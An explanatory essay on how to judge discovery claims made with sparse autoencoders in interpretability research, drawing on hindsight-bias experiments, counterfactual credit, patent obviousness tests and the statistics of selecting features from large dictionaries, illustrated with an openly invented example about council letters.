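# Hindsight Bias and Counterfactual Credit in Interpretability's Claims of Discovery

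## What a discovery claim from a sparse autoencoder says

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, that nobody designed to be readable. Since about 2023, researchers have often used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break activations into readable parts. An SAE is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of dictionary features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature may respond to mentions of the Byzantine Empire, another to direct requests.

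In a discovery claim, a research team reports that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature revealed a fact nobody knew before, about the model itself or about the texts, cells or chess positions it processes. Such claims are hard to judge. People who have just learned a result tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias, so a real discovery can seem obvious once it is announced. Chance can have the opposite effect, since a few features out of thousands will look meaningful by accident. Even when a finding is real and new, the SAE may have contributed little, because a team without one might have reached it at about the same time.

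### From activations to labelled features

Write one activation as $x$, a list of $D$ numbers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, give a common form of SAE, the TopK form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix with $M$ rows, one for each feature, and adds a second offset to get $M$ scores. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The decoder, on the right, uses the matrix $W_{dec}$, whose columns are the features' directions in activation space. It rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$, the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its score, plus the offset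 $b_{dec}$. With five features and $K = 2$, the scores (0.1, 2.3, −0.4, 0.9, 0.2) become (0, 2.3, 0, 0.9, 0), so $\hat{x}$ is 2.3 times the second direction plus 0.9 times the fourth, plus $b_{dec}$.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to shrink the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2$$

The loss depends only on how accurately the SAE reconstructs its input. It does not measure whether a person could understand a feature, let alone whether the feature corresponds to anything new. It is an empirical and somewhat surprising fact that people can so often understand SAE features.

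*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in language models, used public SAEs with between 16,000 and 131,000 features per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, it used SAEs from seven layers, with roughly 900,000 features in total. That is too many for people to read, so a language model usually writes the feature labels. In the basic method that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers show the model some texts where a feature is strong and others where it is weak, and ask what the strong ones have in common. To check the label, a language model marks which texts in a further set contain the labeled concept, and the researchers measure how well its marks agree with the feature's values.

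### One invented feature and the choices behind it

Suppose a team wants to know why a city council answers some letters and ignores others. The team has 10,000 letters and a record of which ones got a reply. After a few weeks, it announces that an SAE has discovered that the council answers letters that mention a deadline. Someone on the team made a choice at each step leading to this claim.

| Step | What the team chose | What it could have chosen |
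|---|---|---|
| Data | All letters from one year | Several years, or paper letters only |
| Model and layer | A middle layer of an open model | Any other layer, or several |
| SAE | 16,000 features, 50 active at once | A longer or shorter list |
| One value per letter | The feature's highest value on any word | Its average, or its value on the last word |
| Filter | The 20 features that differ most between answered and ignored letters | A regression that keeps a few features |
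| Label | A summary of the ten strongest letters | A summary that includes middling ones |
| Report | The deadline feature | Any of the other 19 |
| Story | Officials respond to urgency | The law sets time limits for permit applications, which tend to contain dates |

No entry in the middle column is a mistake. Statisticians call choices like these researcher degrees of freedom, meaning decisions left open until the researchers have seen the data, each of which can change the result. The size of the effect varies. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried several such variants in 2025 while testing SAEs as detectors of harmful requests. Picking features by difference in averages and by regression gave similar results, but training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap to the method they were comparing it with.

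The last two rows of the table show the most serious problems with the invented claim. The team looked at 20 labels and wrote about the one that made a good sentence, which is post hoc selection. With 16,000 candidates, some convincing correlations will pass the filter by chance. The team then explained the correlation by saying that officials feel hurried. But the feature responds to phrases like "by 1 March", and its values don't distinguish an official who feels hurried from a legal duty to answer permit applications within a month. The correlation could hold in every future year even if the explanation is wrong.

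### True, new, or found anyway

"Discovered" runs together three questions about the deadline claim.

- **Is it true?** The team can check on letters it did not use before, and it can compare permit applications with the rest to test the story as well as the correlation.
- **Is it new?** That takes a search of the literature on public administration, and probably a conversation with someone who has worked in a council office.
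- **Would somebody have found it without the SAE?** Nothing in the letters or in the library settles this, because it concerns what another team would have done with the same letters and the same weeks.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for listing the ways in which two language models behave differently. One method used an SAE. The other used only a language model, which described the differences between pairs of replies, and a clustering step that grouped the descriptions. Both methods found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more. A direct count confirmed this, putting Markdown tables at 0.7% for the older version and 13.9% for the newer. The finding was also new, in that nobody had documented it, but the SAE earns little credit because the method without one found it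 too.

The SAE has a better case on mathematical notation, which rose from 5.2% to 11.1%, because the SAE method reported the rise outright while the other method gave only an indirect sign of it. In a separate test, on a model further trained on risky financial advice, only the method without an SAE detected how short the replies had become (68.1 tokens on average, against 495.8). One comparison per pair of models is thin evidence about either method, but it is the right kind of evidence because it includes what a method without an SAE found on the same models.

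### Counterfactual credit

The last of the three questions has a natural measure. Counterfactual credit is the probability of making a finding with the tool minus the probability of making it with the best alternative on the same budget $B$, where the budget covers working hours, money and computing time:

$$C(B) = P(\text{found} \mid \text{tool}, B) - P(\text{found} \mid \text{best alternative}, B)$$

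Suppose 60 out of 100 teams with an SAE and 40 hours would notice the deadline pattern, and 45 out of 100 would notice it if they instead spent the 40 hours giving a language model batches of letters and asking it for patterns. The credit is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Compared with a team that did nothing, the SAE would seem to deserve 0.60, four times as much, and an announcement that reports only the discovery encourages that comparison. For a harder pattern, the numbers might be 20 and 2 out of 100. The credit is then 0.18, slightly higher, although four in five teams with the SAE miss the pattern. The credit can also be negative, for instance if training the SAE takes 30 of the 40 hours.

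A variant counts time. The Progress Forum essay *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* separates how much later work a discovery influenced from how much longer the world would have waited for it without the discoverer. Its example is oxygen. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered it in 1772 and Joseph Priestley did so independently in 1774, so the discovery had enormous influence while Scheele's own contribution, on this measure, was about two years. For a tool, the time gained is the expected time to the finding with the best alternative minus the expected time with the tool. Both measures come from the same pair of curves, here with invented numbers:

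| By the end of week | Found with SAE | Found with best alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The SAE's credit for a given budget is the gap in that budget's row, which is 0.30 for two weeks and 0.05 for four. The average time it saves is the sum of the gaps. If teams that still have nothing after four weeks are counted as finding the pattern in the fifth, that is 0.65 weeks, or about four and a half days. With a long enough budget, almost any tool will therefore look dispensable, even one that reliably saves time.

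Whether making a finding a few days earlier matters depends on how much later work needs it. A commenter on the forum post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* offers a simple model in which important discoveries have to come in sequence, one a year, so making one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. The same commenter mentions Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity were neglected until several other scientists rediscovered them decades later. Mendel got credit for being first, but the commenter thinks his work made little counterfactual difference because the field reached the laws without him.

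Not everyone accepts counterfactual credit as the right measure. One reply to the Progress Forum essay holds that an idea's total influence matters more in most contexts, and that the counterfactual view adds little beyond the advice to work in neglected areas. Another reply denies that effort is wasted when a second group was about to make the same discovery, since that group understands the discovery at once and can build on it. Both points seem fair for the history of science, but they apply less to someone deciding whether to train an SAE or spend the week prompting a language model, because prompting is an available option that takes a definite amount of time.

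The second probability is hard to estimate in practice because an announcement records one success with the tool and nothing about what would have happened without it. Estimating it requires a baseline arm, a comparison group that does the same task on the same budget without the tool, and a rule for deciding when the two groups have found the same thing. That rule can change the estimate. The language-model method of Kempf and colleagues found that the newer Gemini "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in Markdown. A strict rule would count these as separate discoveries, and a lenient one would count them as the same.

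Credit can also bear on whether a finding is true. The Alignment Forum post *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that using an insight to solve a problem no one else can, even a toy problem, is evidence that the insight is real.

### What Peng and colleagues mean by "unknown"

The most direct defence of SAEs as tools for discovery is the position paper by Peng and colleagues. It starts from a run of bad results for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that those using SAE features did no better than those using the raw activations. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested an SAE on 500 concepts. Four simple baselines, including prompting, were better at detecting a concept in a text, and prompting was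 also better at making a model write about one.

Peng and colleagues point out that in all these tasks the concept is an input, which the researcher names and the method has to act on. An SAE is at a disadvantage on such tasks because its reconstruction carries less information than the activation it copies. SAEs have succeeded on tasks where the concept is an output, which the method has to find. The two main examples that Peng and colleagues give are a search for the concepts that predict clicks on news headlines and a study of the concepts that Anthropic's model Claude represents while it plans a rhyme or adds two numbers. Answering such questions requires a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search and rich enough to contain the answer, and an SAE supplies one.

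They add a good argument that a feature with many errors can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and discard the feature. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still be a useful source of hypotheses. Labeling the data directly can catch false suggestions, but not concepts that the SAE lacks altogether, because nobody checks a hypothesis that was never suggested. Kempf and colleagues concede the same blind spot in their own scoring.

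The position depends on the word "unknown". A footnote defines a concept as unknown when "the researcher or practitioner cannot specify the particular concept that answers their question". The concept may still be familiar once it is found. In the paper's example, a researcher can be familiar with surprise as an emotion without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks.

This definition is sensible for sorting tasks, but it is much weaker than "would not otherwise have been found". It describes what one researcher knows at one moment, so an answer can count as unknown even if it is already in a textbook. More important for credit, it doesn't compare methods. If the team gave the council letters to an intern, who reported the deadline pattern a week later, the intern would have discovered an unknown. So would a topic model (a statistical method that groups words that occur together) or a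 language model with a plain prompt, if it found the pattern. In the invented figures above, the deadline pattern was unknown to the teams with the SAE and to the teams without it, and it would have been just as unknown if the credit had come out at zero.

If a researcher could have named the concept beforehand, testing it directly would have been easy, and a tool that surfaced it could earn little counterfactual credit. A concept therefore almost has to be unknown for the tool to earn that credit, but being unknown is far from enough.

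Peng and colleagues go beyond their definition when they claim a comparative advantage for SAEs. They cite tests in which the headline method beat prompting, topic models and other baselines. The stronger claim needs this sort of evidence for each task. Their other examples of successful discovery include an SAE method by Nick Jiang and colleagues for telling model versions apart. When Kempf and colleagues adapted that method for their comparison, it performed about as well as the method that used no SAE.

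### What Google DeepMind's team tested, and what it left open

Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in prompts to a chat model, then tested them on data from other sources and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that the classifiers had not seen. Linear classifiers on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. Classifiers that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear classifiers on the unfamiliar data, where the team had hoped they would do better. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The experiment tested only harmful intent, a concept the researchers named in advance, so the result falls on the "known" side of Peng and colleagues' line, although it is often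 cited against SAEs in general.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said much the same at the time in an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the post's comments. Nanda wrote that the early hopes for SAEs had been to find unknown unknowns, represent them crisply and ideally break a model down completely. Finding unknown unknowns "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone", and the team had tested the other hopes. Nanda also thought that most of the attractive uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, and leaned towards making that a central aim of the field, though he saw good arguments on both sides. Marks valued discovery less, and put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems that nobody had anticipated. By December of that year, the team had turned to work that researchers can check on objective tasks tied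 to safety goals, as Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

An unknown unknown is also a more demanding standard than the position paper's "unknown." The headline researchers knew they wanted to find out what makes people click, but didn't have the answer. With Marks's unanticipated problem, nobody has thought to ask the question.

Smith and colleagues did make one small discovery with their SAEs. Their harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections and differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets, which a classifier could exploit. The SAE-based classifiers quickly exposed these cues, and the team cleaned the data. The finding was true and new to the team, but they added that they could plausibly have made it without SAEs, given more time. They pointed to Kantamneni and colleagues, who had matched SAEs at this task with simpler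 methods. By Smith and colleagues' own estimate, the SAEs saved some time, though they did not say how much.

Another commenter compared SAEs to clustering algorithms and thought it still unclear whether they generate hypotheses better than techniques that use only a model's outputs or that avoid the large cost of training something first. In a comparison on equal budgets, that training cost counts against the SAE. A team that downloads a public SAE avoids almost all of that cost, so the same finding can earn the tool more credit in 2026 than it would have if the team had needed to train the SAE itself.

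## How knowing a result changes judgements of how obvious it was

Anyone who estimates an SAE's counterfactual credit after an announcement already knows the finding. To judge whether a team without the SAE would have found it, they have to imagine not knowing it, and people are bad at this. Psychologists have measured this difficulty since the 1970s. Patent examiners routinely have to make the same kind of judgement.

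### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the 1975 paper that began this research. Fischhoff gave Israeli students short passages about events they were unlikely to know, each with four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and included facts favouring each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in mountains that suited them, and the British officers became cautious only after heavy setbacks. The other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients.

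Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One read the passage alone. The other four read it with an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups read something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four outcomes in the light of the passage. These are the averages for the war, with about 20 students in each group:

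| Possible outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with 24 reported outcomes in total. For every one, students who had read that the outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not been told an outcome. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled, rising most for the outcomes that had looked least likely beforehand. If the same holds for research findings, the discoveries that were most surprising will lose the most surprise when people judge them afterwards.

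The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students who weren't told the outcome gave 4.28 to the fact that the officers learned caution only late. Those told of a British victory gave it 5.78, and those told of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Similarly, a reader checking a discovery claim against the literature probably notices the one old paper that hinted at the finding and overlooks the fifty that hinted at something else.

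Some of the rise could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone who has drawn two of each should give the fifth ball a 50% chance of being blue. If it is blue, they should then think the chance had been somewhat higher. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won may likewise learn something true about mountain warfare.

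Fischhoff's second experiment removes most of this excuse. He gave 80 other students the passages with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". Their answers can be checked against the estimates of students who really did not know. In 13 of 16 cases, the students told the outcome still gave it a higher probability than the uninformed group had. The average excess was 9.2 points, not significantly below the 10.8 of the first experiment. Two of the three exceptions, which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error, came from the war passage.

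In the third experiment, 94 students guessed what students elsewhere, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome overestimated how likely the others had thought it, by 8.7 points on average. Of the three experiments, this one is the closest to judging credit for a discovery. A reviewer who already knows about the deadline pattern in the council's letters, and writes that any competent team would have noticed it, is also guessing what people without that knowledge would have thought.

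### Scientific results, and explaining the opposite

In *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff tested judgements about scientific experiments, which can be repeated, unlike battles and therapy cases. Participants read descriptions of studies, such as one in which researchers injected a virgin rat with blood from a rat that had just given birth, to see whether it would behave like a mother. The foresight group did not know the first trial's result. For each possible result, they estimated how likely further trials would be to repeat it if the first trial had produced it. The hindsight group learned that one of the results had occurred and estimated how likely further trials would be to repeat it.

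This design also answers the urn objection. A foresight participant who supposes that the injected rat behaved like a mother has the same information as a hindsight participant who has read that it did. Their estimates should agree, but the hindsight group was more confident that the result would repeat. Besides affecting judgements of novelty, knowing a result therefore makes it seem more reliable, which is dangerous when the result may be a chance correlation.

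Slovic and Fischhoff then asked hindsight participants to consider how they would have explained the opposite result. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Readers can easily do the same exercise with a discovery claim. If the SAE had shown that the council ignores letters that mention a deadline, someone would have explained that officials resent pressure, or that such letters tend to reach the right desk after the date has passed. Both explanations sound about as plausible as the one about urgency. A reader who has written them down has less reason to think that the real finding was obvious all along.

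### How large the effect is

Later studies mostly find a smaller effect than Fischhoff's tables suggest, and one careful study barely finds it. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) replicated one experiment from each of the two papers. The open-science group FORRT lists the results in its online atlas of replications. For the 1975 experiment in which participants try to ignore the outcome, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists an effect of *d* = 0.60 in 890 people. Here *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.60 means the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 73% of those who don't. For the experiment on scientific results, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists *d* = 0.40 in 608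 people.

In contrast, Seda and colleagues report in *Hindsight Bias* that a preregistered direct replication of the same 1975 experiment, with 431 participants in Brazil, found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all their comparisons gave a small effect (*d* = 0.12). FORRT's atlas contains another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, which also measured depressive symptoms. It may belong to the same project, in which case it should not count as a second failure.

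Meta-analyses, which average over many studies, fall in between. An early one found an effect of *r* = .17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35. It estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome they learned. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found *d* = 0.39.

Even a modest average effect can matter for credit, because credit is often small too. In the council example, 60 of 100 teams succeeded with an SAE and 45 of 100 without one. Suppose a critic knows the first figure but estimates the second by intuition, and knowing the finding raises that estimate by Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points. The critic then estimates that about 56 teams would succeed without an SAE, and the credit falls from 0.15 to 0.04. The SAE now looks almost useless, and the critic would have no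 way to notice the mistake.

### The reader who knew it and the author who was surprised

Hindsight can distort the memory of the people who made a finding as well as the judgement of those who read about it. In early 1972, just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events that they had originally rated very unlikely happened anyway, but they remembered giving almost none of these events such low estimates.

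People's recall of their earlier estimates can also shift without any feedback on the particular question. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß et al., 2023) found the bias in people who had learned the true values only of other objects in the same field. These people also got better at estimating new objects, so part of the bias may be a side effect of ordinary learning. A researcher who has worked with an SAE for six months may therefore misremember what they believed at the start.

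The evidence applies directly to readers who call a known finding obvious, because their position is close to that of the participants in Fischhoff's second and third experiments and in his work with Slovic, though the doubts already mentioned about the size of the effect remain. The Nixon study bears directly on authors' memories, but its participants erred towards remembering that they had expected the result. It therefore doesn't support the suspicion that authors remember more surprise than they felt. If anything, authors who sincerely remember being surprised do so despite this bias.

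That suspicion needs another basis, and the rewards for novelty provide an obvious one. *The “scientific surprise” two-step* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses researchers who present a result as both predicted by their theory and surprising. The post grants that a result can be both, for instance if the theory is a fringe one. But a result that truly surprised the people who found it was probably exploratory, and they should present it that way. An interpretability team that stresses its surprise is therefore also implying that it has yet to test the finding on fresh data.

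### Warnings and written records

Telling people about hindsight bias does very little to reduce it. *I knew it all along* recounts Fischhoff's 1977 finding that the effect remained when participants knew about it and were told to avoid it. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, and that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might work better.

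Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, based loosely on a lawsuit over a flood. One group judged in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution. A second group heard the same expert testimony in a mock trial set after the flood. A third group watched the same trial, but the judge ended it with a warning about hindsight. Most of the first group thought the precaution wasn't worth its cost, while most of the mock jurors thought the city had been negligent to go without it. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

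A written record made beforehand seems a more promising remedy, and Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018), in *The preregistration revolution*, recommend preregistration partly for this reason. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, tested this on 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Preregistration was unrelated to how expected the presenters found their results afterwards (*r* = −.01). Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes the study's conclusion that "the generality of the hindsight bias phenomenon has been overestimated".

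Their study is correlational, relies on the presenters' own reports, and measures a feeling. Even if a written record doesn't change how a researcher feels about a result, other people can read what the researcher expected in March instead of asking in October. But the finding does mean that a preregistered team cannot treat its own sense of surprise, or lack of it, as more reliable than anyone else's. Collecting forecasts from outsiders before the results are out similarly records what readers expected.

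### Could and would in patent law

Patent offices and courts already know what an invention is when they judge whether it was obvious. In Europe, examiners ask whether it would have been obvious to a "person skilled in the art", an imaginary practitioner who knows everything published in the field and can do routine experiments but has no inventive talent. They first pick the closest earlier technology, then work out what technical problem the invention solves compared with it. They must phrase that problem without hinting at the solution. Finally, they ask whether anything in the earlier publications would have led the skilled person to the invention.

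At this last step they use the could-would test. The examiner has to show that the skilled person would have modified the earlier technology in the right way, because something in the earlier publications prompted them to, expecting to solve the problem. Showing only that they could have done so isn't enough, since an examiner who already knows the invention can nearly always show that.

In the United States, the Supreme Court set out the standard in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). A court establishes what was already known, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. It may then consider other evidence, including commercial success, a long-felt but unsolved need, and the failure of others to solve the problem. The justices noted that such evidence may help guard against hindsight. Lower courts later added a stricter safeguard, requiring a challenger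 to point to some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine the known elements.

In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about a patent on an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court rejected the rigid use of that requirement. The Court acknowledged the danger of hindsight, but held that judges may also rely on common sense, and that a combination may be obvious if a skilled person had only a limited number of known, predictable options to try. Relying on common sense makes hindsight harder to guard against, because judges apply it after learning the answer, when the experiments give little reason to trust it.

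Gregory Mandel (2006), a law professor, measured hindsight bias in *Patently Non-Obvious*. He gave mock jurors a technical problem and the earlier technology, and asked whether a solution would have been obvious. Some of them also learned what the inventor had come up with. In both of his scenarios, one of them about teaching people to throw baseball pitches, jurors who knew the solution were more than twice as likely to call it obvious. When jurors were told to avoid hindsight, most of the gap remained. In a follow-up study prepared while *KSR* was before the Court, Mandel found that jury instructions based on the *Graham* factors and on the teaching requirement did not solve the problem either. The results suggest that legal instructions do little to reduce hindsight bias, though his participants were lay people, and a patent examiner with years in one technical field may do better.

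### What carries over to a claim about a feature

The distinction between "could" and "would" applies here almost unchanged. After the council announcement, a critic might search the letters for dates and find the same correlation in ten minutes. That shows that a team without an SAE could have found it, but not that one would have, because the critic searched for dates only after reading about them. A classifier trained on an already named concept likewise shows only that the concept could have been found. The comparison by Kempf and colleagues comes closer to showing "would", because nobody told the language-model method to look for tables.

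The European rule on phrasing the problem is just as useful, and easier to break by accident. A fair baseline gets the instruction "find out what separates the answered letters from the ignored ones". Adding "consider time expressions" would give away half the finding. The person who writes the baseline's instructions usually knows the result, so it would be safer to use the SAE team's original wording, if a record of it exists.

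Outside evidence is harder to transfer. The failure of others is good evidence when people have worked on a question for years, as publishers have on what makes readers click. But many discovery claims concern a model released a few months earlier, or a question nobody had asked, so the lack of earlier findings shows only that nobody looked. Even after a long record of failure, the credit may belong to something other than the SAE. If researchers failed for a decade and then succeeded in the year they got a much larger dataset, the dataset deserves at least as much credit. Commercial success corresponds roughly to citations and press coverage, which depend more on how interesting a finding is than on how hard it was to make.

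Whether *KSR*'s limited number of options makes a finding obvious to try depends on where the list of options came from. If practitioners already had ten standard ideas about why councils ignore letters, and deadlines were one of them, then the finding was obvious to try and the SAE deserves little credit. An SAE's list of 20 candidates is also short, but a critic can't use it to argue that the answer was obvious, since producing the list required running the SAE.

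The imaginary skilled person is the device that interpretability researchers need least. Examiners have to imagine this person because they can't send an engineer back to the time before the invention. A research group can often do something close to that by giving the letters to people who have not heard of the finding, or to a language model whose training ended before the announcement, and counting how often they report the deadline pattern. They correspond to Fischhoff's group that read the passage without being told the outcome, and the count replaces a judgement made in hindsight with a measurement. The test costs money, and it gets harder once a finding is famous, because few people are still unaware of it and newer models have probably been trained on text about it.

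Even if all of these devices work, obviousness would still differ from counterfactual credit, because it is a property of the invention and not of the tool used to find it. Under American patent law, how someone made an invention, whether by a flash of insight or ten years of trial and error, explicitly does not affect whether they can patent it. A team might use an SAE to find something that no ordinary researcher would have reached but that another new method would have found just as quickly. The finding would pass the patent test, but the SAE would deserve no counterfactual credit. Conversely, a finding that any skilled person would have made within a month fails the patent test, but an SAE that produces it in the first week deserves credit for saving up to three weeks.

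## Picking a few features out of thousands

Novelty and credit only matter if a finding is true, and a long list of features will produce plenty of false ones. Suppose the council team tests each of an SAE's 16,384 features for a link with replies and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01. The p-value is the probability that a feature with no real link would look at least this closely linked by chance. If no feature had anything to do with replies, the average number passing would still be

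$$16{,}384 \times 0.01 \approx 164$$

Features that respond to similar texts tend to pass or fail together, so the count varies more between sets of letters, but its average stays the same. A language model will write a readable label for each of the 164.

### Why the best few look stronger than they are

Selection also exaggerates the findings that are true. Suppose the team has only 400 letters, and 200 of the features have a true correlation of 0.10 with replies while the rest have none. With 400 letters, chance typically moves a measured correlation by about 0.05 in either direction, and a feature needs about 0.13 to reach p < 0.01. On average, the team would then see this:

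| | Useless features | Real features |
|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 16,184 | 200 |
| Pass p < 0.01 | 162 | 56 |
| Among the ten strongest | 2 or 3 | 7 or 8 |
| Average measured correlation in the top ten, ignoring sign | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| True correlation | 0 | 0.10 |

About three quarters of the features that pass are flukes. The ten strongest are mostly real, but their measured correlations are about twice the true value, because a real feature usually needs some luck to reach the top ten. The measured values don't help distinguish real features from flukes. On 400 new letters, the correlations would fall to about 0.10 for the real features and about zero for the flukes, so researchers should test features on data they did not use to select them. Collecting 10,000 letters would remove most of the exaggeration, but about 160 useless features would still pass, with correlations of around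 0.03.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To limit the chance of even one fluke to 5%, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. With 400 letters, a feature would need a measured correlation of about 0.23, and on average fewer than one of the 200 real features would reach it.

### The choices multiply

The 164 flukes come from one dictionary and one analysis. Before reaching that analysis, the team has at least six researcher degrees of freedom:

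- the layer of the model;
- the dictionary size, meaning how many features the SAE has;
- the sparsity, meaning how many features can be active at once;
- the activation threshold above which a feature counts as present in a letter;
- the example set from which a language model writes the label;
- the labelling prompt.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on it at five sparsity levels, from 80 to 320 active features. The choice of layer and sparsity level allows 130 analyses, and two dictionary sizes and two activation thresholds bring the number to 520. At 164 flukes each, that makes about 85,000, although many would be the same accidental pattern recurring in a neighbouring layer or a larger dictionary. A team can try analyses until one gives a good story, then describe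 that one, without running all 520.

Changing the example set or the prompt doesn't change which features survive, but it does change what the team says it has found. Three example sets and two prompts give six possible labels for the deadline feature, perhaps including "formal dates" and "polite pressure". A team can have good reasons to make these changes. The economist Jacob Carlson, whose method comes up below, warns that the labels that come with public SAEs are usually poor on unfamiliar kinds of text, so a careful team will write new ones from its own letters.

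### Good labels from networks that have learned nothing

Teams often support a label with a score for how well it predicts the feature's behaviour. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

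- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights that match the mean and variance of the trained ones, including the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token, a word or piece of a word);
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

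The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, wrote a label for each feature from texts that strongly activated it. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random networks did worse at the smallest sizes, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. One feature from a fully randomised network responded to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.960. Another was labelled "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scored 0.946, although the examples printed with it all contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir".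 If the appendix has paired the label with the right examples, a high score doesn't guarantee that a label is right.

A random network scrambles its input, but the word "vegetables" still produces similar activations each time it appears, so an SAE can recover it. Heap and colleagues give toy examples in which random networks preserve this kind of structure and others in which they seem to strengthen it, and leave open which matters more. They also found a difference that the label scores didn't capture. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate labels, while features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

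Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score cannot show that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested only one family of models and used a single model to both write and score the labels.

How much this matters depends on the subject of the claim. If the council team says that letters with deadlines get answers, a feature from a random network could support the claim, since the claim is about letters. But the random network would weaken the claim to credit, because counting words would probably have worked too. If the team instead says that the model has learned a concept of urgency, a label score that a random network can match is no evidence for it.

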